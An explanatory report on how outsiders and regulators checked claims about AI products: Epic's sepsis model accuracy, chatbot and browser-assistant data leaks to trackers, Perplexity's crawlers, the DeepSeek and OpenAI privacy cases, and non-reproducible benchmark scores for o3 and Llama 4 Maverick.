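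Epic also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. In 2021, tuning seems to have meant mainly choosing a cut-off. Epic's objection would have been stronger if tuning had meant retraining the model on local patients, which can improve its AUC. But Dutta and colleagues describe the first version as having "static coefficients," meaning that every hospital ran the same formula. Epic's documents began recommending in 2022 that hospitals train the model on their own data, a change that STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called "a major shift."

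Epic pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, the same 183 behind the 7% figure. But to find them, the hospital would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients. Epic also told TechTarget that the model had identified patients "up to 4 hours earlier" than clinicians. That is the best case, and the median lead time could still have been zero.

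Epic had a better answer to the charge of secrecy, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems and that customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website. Epic's customers therefore had more information about its model than most people studying COMPAS had about that system, although the public did not.

After the 2024 study, Epic said that other organisations had reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Cull and colleagues, for example, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the hospital introduced alerts from the model. Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly vulnerable to bias. The study identified patients by billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may diagnose milder cases in patients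 who would have survived anyway. Still, a model with a poor AUC could help if its alerts made staff pay more attention to sepsis, and the Michigan studies did not test for that.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The new version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires evidence of organ dysfunction along with a suspected infection.

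Wong and colleagues, a team that included Singh and other Michigan researchers, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. Dutta and colleagues tested it on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. At Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 visits and a version without local training. The results under Sepsis-3 were:

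| Study | Local training | AUC | Precision when catching about 60% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Epic had told Wong's team that its own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures and the outside results roughly agree. The new version also beat the old one at all four health systems that compared them on the same patients. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors acted, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, its median lead over doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

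Dutta and colleagues concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. Excluding scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made almost no difference, but their conclusion is a little generous because excluding scores after the first lactate test lowered the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition from 0.89 to 0.75.

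These AUCs also depend on who is in the sample. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were to the emergency department and ended without admission. Ranking a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle raises a model's AUC, but doctors don't need a model to tell those patients apart. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Some of the patients the model can't help are not in the AUC at all. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, a cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of the total. (No model could have given patients who were septic within an hour of arriving much warning, but a hospital estimating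 how many cases the software will catch needs to include them.)

Tuttle and colleagues object to summarising a stay by a single high score, because doctors receive alerts one at a time. They also evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true one rose from 6 to 24. Dutta and colleagues found a smaller drop, with an AUC of 0.84 when they evaluated individual scores over eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference. The method probably matters too, because Tuttle's team compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's AUC did not benefit from higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

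Sepsis-3 may set the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition. At Mass General Brigham, the Epic model's median warning at the best-balanced cut-off came 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition.

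None of the three studies measured whether the second version saves lives. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Why hospitals could run the test

Epic's software calculated scores throughout each patient's stay, and the hospitals' records contained those scores along with the doctors' orders, the test results and the evidence of who developed sepsis. For the 2024 study, the researchers only had to extract this existing data, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

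Hospitals also record what happens to patients the model does not flag, so the researchers could count missed cases. They could apply their own definition of sepsis and discard late scores without knowing how the formula worked.

Michigan Medicine is an Epic customer and uses the model, so its researchers were not complete outsiders. But they were independent of Epic, which made the accuracy claim, and a hospital has little to gain from showing that a tool it uses works badly.

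Testing the model becomes harder once staff can see its alerts. A false alarm may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, those orders help determine whether the patient counts as a case, so the alert can appear to have been correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided the problem by storing the model's scores without showing them to clinicians.

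Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to support the data scientists needed for this validation.

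## What chatbot services say about user data and what their traffic shows

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model because they held years of patient records. Checking a chatbot's privacy policy takes only an account, a computer, and software that records what the browser sends. These recordings can show that a service passes a conversation to an advertising company, but not how long the service keeps the conversation on its own servers or whether it uses it to train a model. Outsiders have had to rely on regulators for information about storage and training.

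### Recording what leaves the browser

Browsers encrypt their traffic, so researchers have to get around the encryption to read it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) sent a laptop's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. They set the browser to trust mitmproxy's security certificate, which let mitmproxy decrypt each request, log it and pass it on.

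The researcher then opens a new account under a known name and email address, types a fixed prompt, and searches the log for all three. The search has to include disguised forms. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) unpacked compressed data and looked for hashes, which are codes computed from a piece of text. The same email address always produces the same hash, so two companies can match a customer without exchanging the address.

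Finally, the researcher works out who owns each domain that received the data and compares the list with the privacy policy.

Many leaks come from ordinary web analytics. A site owner who installs a tool such as Google Analytics gets a report of the title and address of each page that visitors open. Chatbots usually give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises what the user asked. The same tool then reports something very different (the chatbot title here is invented):

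| Part of the report | On a shop's website | On a chatbot's website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page title | Men's running shoes | Expired visa and divorce |
| Page address | The product's page | The page of one conversation |
| Cookie | An identifier for this browser | An identifier for this browser |

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined nine chatbots using a modified browser that also logs which script read which part of the page. Six leaked the prompt or title as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation, because the analytics tools treated this as a new page view. A test that only submits one prompt would therefore miss some leaks.

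### Browser assistants on private pages

Browser assistants are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. Vekaria and colleagues tested ten in Chrome, though UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* lists only nine, omitting Wiseone. They visited 20 websites with each assistant, half of them private pages such as a university health portal, an email inbox and a tax-refund form, using their own accounts. On each page they asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question.

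An assistant that summarises a page on a remote server has to send the page there, so some of what they found is simply how the product works. They also found no sign that any of the ten monitored browsing while the user wasn't using it. But the developers had described their data collection in the Chrome Web Store, and some of those descriptions don't fit the traffic:

| Assistant | Data the developer disclosed collecting | What the assistant sent |
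| --- | --- | --- |
| Harpa | Personal information, activity, web history, website content | The full page on all 20 sites |
| Merlin | Personal information, location | Page content, form entries, chat history |
| Perplexity | None | The user's question, the page's address |

Harpa also stated on its store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata." Vekaria and colleagues consider this promise broken because Harpa sent health records, student records and private messages to its servers. Harpa could answer that sending a page for processing isn't collecting it, and traffic can't show whether the company kept anything. But this defence is hard to reconcile with Harpa's own disclosure, which listed website content among the data it collects. Perplexity, which disclosed "none," could use the same defence without this inconsistency.

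The conflict is clearer for Merlin, whose developer had not disclosed that it collected website content. Merlin was the only assistant that captured what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the tax-refund page. It also sent users' questions to Google Analytics, which was not necessary for answering them.

Other designs were possible. Perplexity's extension sent only a page's address to the company's server, which then tried to fetch the page and could not reach anything behind the user's login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site.

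The study is weaker on the law and on profiling. Vekaria and colleagues wrote that collecting health records without consent clearly violates HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, and an extension that a patient installs is usually none of these.

To infer whether an assistant's server had stored a profile of the user, the researchers told each assistant about an invented rich Californian who loved horses, then asked five yes-or-no questions about him. An extension called Copilot, with about 30,000 installs, answered all five correctly in a new tab. But it kept the whole chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question, so it did not need a profile on a server. Two other assistants, Monica and Sider, said yes to the questions about age and horses even when the researchers had told them nothing. Their answers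 were the same after the researchers had visited ten revealing web pages, so this part of the test gives no evidence that the two assistants built profiles from browsing.

Vekaria and colleagues report no replies from the developers.

### Trackers inside chatbots

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and the rest for education, health or legal questions. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to companies that track users for analytics or advertising, and nine sent the exact prompt. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, and the browser then sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt for each question. Some health chatbots passed on a prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

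Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked a conversation title or prompt. Eight of these also sent the user's email address to the company that received the title or prompt, which could then attach a name to it. The traffic does not show whether any company did so.

Jazlan and colleagues had tested 20 chatbots a month earlier with the prompt "pregnancy test near me." They found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the prompt and readable parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits so a site's owner can replay them. Bekos and colleagues did not find any of these three sending out exact prompts. The companies may have changed their settings between the two studies, or the later study may have missed compressed text.

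Both teams compared the traffic with the privacy policies. All 20 policies that Jazlan and colleagues read disclosed that the service might use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, but eight described the recipients only by category. A policy that allows sharing with "business partners" covers almost any recipient. A user may be shocked to learn that the partner is an advertising network and the data includes the topic of a conversation, but the company has not violated its policy. The complaint is that the company told users too little, and a regulator would have to decide whether the wording was specific enough.

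Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn have less of an excuse, because their policies named particular recipients but left out Clarity, the one that received the text of conversations. Readers will reasonably assume that such a list includes the important recipients.

Bekos and colleagues report that several services said they did not sell user data or share it for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their sites collected conversation titles. This comes closer to a broken promise, but the paper doesn't match the statements to particular services, so a reader can't check any one of them. The statements about advertising also concern the purpose of sharing data. A request to Meta shows what Meta received, but not why the chatbot's owner sent it or how Meta used it.

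Bekos and colleagues think the services installed standard tools without considering what a chatbot's page titles contain. This seems right for most of them, since shops use the same scripts, but it is less of an excuse for a company that has been warned. After the team reported its findings, TheLawGPT fixed its tracker, four companies forwarded the report to their staff, and two acknowledged it. ChatGPT and Grok had already removed the trackers that collected conversation titles.

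The team tested free accounts from the eastern United States and accepted every cookie request. A European user who refuses cookies might see fewer leaks.

### When an address gives access to a conversation

If anyone with the link to a conversation can open it, sending that link to a tracker gives the tracker access to the conversation. This is the main concern in LeakyLM, a report on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity by researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid. Grok conversations were open by default to anyone with the link, and Grok sent the links to Google, and also to Meta and TikTok if the user accepted cookies. Perplexity conversations were open in the same way for users who weren't logged in.

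IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) presented the findings as applying to all four services. ndurner (2026), in *LeakyLM*, objected that only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have exposed the content of conversations, because on ChatGPT and Claude only the owner can open an unshared link. The researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of trackers reading conversations. ndurner's correction is fair, though ChatGPT did send Google Analytics the titles of free users' conversations, which can reveal a good deal on their own.

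The researchers also told users that the exposure occurred whether or not they used a private mode, but their published table of leaks has no separate results for private mode. Jazlan and colleagues tested private mode directly and found no content or identity reaching any third party. They sent only one private prompt per service, but their test is still better evidence than the unsupported warning.

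xAI, which makes Grok, had not replied to IMDEA's researchers when they published. Perplexity had removed Meta's tracker by 3 April 2026, three days after users filed a class action over it.

For Anthropic's Claude, the researchers found that the browser loaded settings under which Anthropic's servers would forward user events to eleven advertising and analytics services if the user accepted non-essential cookies. The settings for Meta's tracker allowed the user's email address and country to be sent but blocked the conversation title. Because the forwarding would take place between Anthropic's servers and the other companies', it would not appear in browser traffic, and an ad blocker could not stop it. The researchers could not record the forwarding and inferred it from the settings.

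Jazlan and colleagues praised Claude's privacy policy for listing many of the third parties on the site and describing the data they receive, but IMDEA's researchers criticised all four companies, including Anthropic, for broad language that left the data flows unclear. Both can be right, since a user who sees a company named in the policy may not realise that it receives the address of every conversation they open.

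According to Jazlan and colleagues, the notices that users see when they open a private chat mostly concern how long the service keeps the chat and whether it uses the chat for training or personalisation. Outsiders can't check any of this by recording traffic. They can check tracking this way, and it fell sharply in private mode, but the notices made no clear promise about it.

### Perplexity's crawlers, seen by websites

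Website owners can observe some of what a company's servers do when those servers contact their sites. They can also use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors, known as crawlers, which pages not to visit. Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, had said that it respected these rules and that its crawlers identified themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disputed this. It had set up new sites that no search engine listed, barred Perplexity's crawlers from them, and asked Perplexity what the sites contained.

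sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) summarises Cloudflare's findings. When a site blocked the declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

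Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) describes the public dispute that followed. Perplexity said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browsers for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user asked about it is not crawling.

The first reply applies mainly to the daily totals. Disguised requests don't carry Perplexity's name, so Cloudflare had to attribute them using machine learning and network signals, and it could have attributed too many to Perplexity. A correct answer about a page that no search engine lists is much harder to explain away. The second reply raises a real disagreement about what robots.txt covers. But the sites had also blocked Perplexity-User, the name Perplexity gives to visits made on a user's behalf, so their owners had refused those visits too. Cloudflare had an interest in the dispute because it sells tools for blocking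 crawlers.

### DeepSeek and the South Korean regulator

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission soon began an investigation, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without their consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). (MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) puts the number of recipients at four to five.)

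The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. CADE's *Privacy violations* reports that DeepSeek had not properly disclosed the transfers in its privacy policy. The commission did not object to foreign transfers as such. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT also sends data abroad but that DeepSeek "failed to inform users or obtain permission," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

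DeepSeek contested little of this. It acknowledged that it had "insufficiently considered" Korean data protection law, as ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* reports. The company told the commission that it had used Volcano Engine to improve the user experience and had stopped sending prompts to it on 10 April. The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent* adds that the commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already transferred.

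The commission could demand explanations that an independent researcher could not. Nam said that during the investigation DeepSeek had submitted documents about its overseas transfers. Such documents can cover transfers between servers, which never appear in a user's traffic, but they come from the company under investigation. Confirming that DeepSeek and Volcano Engine had deleted the prompts would be even harder, because no outside test can show that a copy no longer exists.

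Thirteen months later, Bekos and colleagues found DeepSeek's website sending conversation titles and users' email addresses to ByteDance's Volcengine, the same cloud business. DeepSeek had told a Korean regulator that it no longer sent prompts, whereas the researchers found titles when testing the website from the United States, so their finding doesn't show that DeepSeek broke its word. But a title summarizes a prompt, and a user reassured by the 2025 statement would probably not have expected titles to go to the same recipient.

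A month earlier, Jazlan and colleagues had tested DeepSeek and found only a chat identifier going to a third party. The difference may be partly because Bekos and colleagues also recorded account creation, when a user enters an email address.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Data retention and model training take place entirely on a company's servers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to hold OpenAI to account for using personal data in training. The case indicates how much even a regulator can learn about these processes.

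The Garante began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 and briefly banned it. The service returned after OpenAI addressed several concerns, including users' right to refuse to have their data used for training, according to ThePrint. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called this the first generative AI fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

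The later court judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), lists what the Garante alleged:

- OpenAI had not notified it of a data breach on 20 March 2023.
- OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data.
- OpenAI's privacy policy did not tell people enough.
- OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages.
- OpenAI had not carried out an earlier order to run an information campaign.

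The allegation about training concerns only OpenAI's legal ground for using personal data. The GDPR requires a company to have one of a fixed set of grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest, before it uses such data, and to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The Garante could therefore ask OpenAI to show that it had settled on a ground in time, and treat the lack of proof as a violation. It did not have to find out what was in the training data or whose conversations OpenAI had kept.

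This is a powerful tool for a regulator that can't inspect every server, because the company has to produce the evidence. But the resulting finding is about OpenAI's justification for training, and the public can't learn from it what OpenAI trained on. The Garante also faulted OpenAI's privacy policy for explaining too little. It did not find that OpenAI had trained on data after promising not to.

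OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, and that the Garante had since recognised the company's "industry-leading approach" to privacy. Neither point concerns whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it started training. The Garante said it had taken OpenAI's cooperation into account when it set the amount.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The Court of Rome suspended it on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment cancelled both the fine and the required information campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini.

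The judgment annulling OpenAI's €15M fine rested almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Under the GDPR, the lead authority for a company active in several EU countries is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI established an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante issued its decision, and the court held that the Garante had lost jurisdiction, as Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, said the court had overturned the substance of the decision, but the court's full reasoning, published later, does not support this.

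The court therefore ruled for OpenAI and against the Garante without deciding whether the company had a legal basis for training. The ruling also means that a company can change which regulator has authority over it during an investigation. The Irish authority would normally lead any new case about how OpenAI used Europeans' data.

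## Benchmark scores that outsiders could not reproduce with the released model

Benchmark scores are much easier to check than OpenAI's training methods, which even regulators learned little about. Once a laboratory releases a model, outsiders can run the same test themselves. In 2025 they did this for two well-publicised scores, OpenAI's for o3 and Meta's for Llama 4, and both released models did far worse than the announcements had suggested.

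### What a score depends on

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes several ways of running one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, on the same 290 problems:

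| How Epoch AI ran GPT-5 | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Once, with the usual token budget | 25% |
| Once, with ten times the budget | 29% |
| 32 times, counting a problem if any run solved it | 46% |

A token is a word or part of one, and a bigger budget lets the model reason for longer. Some of the rise from 25% to 29% may be chance, since GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of the problems. The 46% gives some indication of what models may soon do reliably, but it would mislead a customer, who would get up to 32 different answers without knowing which was right.

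Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by up to 11%. The tasks used can also differ. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score about 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

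A laboratory can test one version of a model and release another under the same name, so its benchmark scores may not apply to the released model. Safety arguments, such as those in Anthropic's risk reports, which the evaluation group METR reviews, have the same weakness if their tests used a different version.

### o3 and the 25% score

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath. BusinessGhana quotes him as adding that with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%." Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI reported a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

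Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power. It also suggests that the questions may have been different, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI tested on 290.

The difference in questions can't explain the whole gap. In Epoch AI's test, o3 solved 10% of 290 problems, or 29. Epoch AI had also made ten problems public and left them out of the test. Even if the earlier 180 problems included the 29 that o3 solved and the ten public ones, and o3 had solved those ten too, it would have scored only 39 out of 180, or 22%. This assumes that the 180 all came from the later set, which seems likely.

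The model itself had also changed. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize had tested the December preview, and it tested the released model in April:

| Version of o3 | Computing effort | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December preview | Low | 76% |
| December preview | High (172 times as much) | 88% |
| Released model | Low | 41% |
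| Released model | Medium | 53% |

The factor of 172 comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, did not train the released model directly on it, and did not offer customers the preview's level of computing. The model version seems to have affected scores on these puzzles more than the amount of computing did, although "low" may not mean the same amount for both versions. At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that result because the tasks a model finishes first tend to be the easy ones.

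Outsiders can't break down the FrontierMath gap in the same way, because they never had the preview model to test on the benchmark. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. Zhou's account fits what OpenAI told ARC Prize.

Chen's statement was probably accurate. He mentioned the heavy computing, and OpenAI's announcement gave a second score of 10% or less. But he compared products that anyone could use with an internal model using more computing than customers would ever get, so the comparison could mislead even if each figure was right. Comparing 10% with 2% would have been fairer to buyers and would still have shown a fivefold improvement.

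### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the FrontierMath test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising that set a month after the o3 announcement.

Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding publicly. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore did not mention OpenAI, as the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's funding either. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company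 was the sponsor, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, but outsiders could not check this in December 2024. A later result is mildly reassuring about a different model, GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports on 48 harder problems. OpenAI had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, and five of those eight were held-back problems. If access made no difference, about three of the eight would be expected to be held-back problems. Eight problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage from access.

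In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Neither o3 score is therefore a precise measure of mathematical ability.

### Llama 4's place on the leaderboard

The leaderboard that Meta cited, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), ranks models by human votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. If models A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that A wins a vote is:

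$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." That version had reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which LMArena added to the leaderboard and which ranked 32nd by 12 April, The Decoder (2025) reported. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the difference in rank makes the gap look larger than it was.

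Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants," according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

Meta had used the word "experimental," and nobody has shown that the score of 1417 was wrong. But Meta offered the score as evidence of Maverick's value, and most readers would assume they could download the model that earned it. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. His admission is much better evidence of intent than the change in rank.

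Epoch AI measured Maverick's score on GPQA Diamond, a fixed set of 198 science questions, at 67%, which is within the margin of error of the 69.8% Meta reported. Epoch AI made the same comparison for one leading model from each of eight developers and found no significant difference for any of them. This covers only one benchmark, but it is evidence against the idea that laboratories routinely inflate their scores.

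### Choosing the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many versions on the leaderboard under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could see every score privately and publish only the best.

Suppose a developer submits five equally good variants, each with a true score of 1200. Each receives a limited number of votes, so the measured scores vary by chance: 1194, 1208, 1199, 1213 and 1186. The developer publishes the highest score, 1213. The extra 13 points are luck, and more votes would tend to bring the score back toward 1200.

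The more variants a developer tests, the luckier the best one is likely to be. If the random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected results are:

| Variants tested | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

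The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another that it showed about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrank to zero as new votes came in. The table's method also gives 11 points if the random error is about 5 points instead of 10, so Arena's estimate of the gain from luck is plausible.

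A developer that picks its highest-scoring variant can be selecting for real differences as well as luck. Singh and colleagues got scores of 1097 and 1059 from two different versions of another model. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model. This is a reasonable defence when the developer releases the model it picked, but the Maverick that Meta released was not the one it had advertised. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 variants scored. Customisation for voters' tastes probably explains more of the gap between the two Mavericks' scores than luck does.

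Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

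### Reporting scores in late 2026

Newer models have long since superseded both. In *Llama 4 Maverick*, Epoch AI ranks that model 160th of 248. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Arena has tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score listed shortly before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release, which removes most of the effect of luck. Developers may still test several variants and keep the scores they don't list private, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every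 score.

Epoch AI now publishes its prompt, token limits and a log of changes to FrontierMath. It also states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra carried a disclaimer that scores "are the maximum at any effort." This is clearer than a remark in a livestream, but customers must still find out for themselves how the model performs at ordinary settings. Forlini reports that OpenAI changed several figures after publishing the announcement. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because customers could not buy that level of effort. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then back up to 83%. That tier has only 41 private problems, so the first drop equals four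 problems.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. The choice of scaffold made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of ARC Prize tasks. ARC Prize measured 99.9% for Astra with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one.

OpenAI measured how often Astra makes things up with an internal benchmark that outsiders could not run. The figure it gave changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra did not even say how many questions the benchmark had.

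## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

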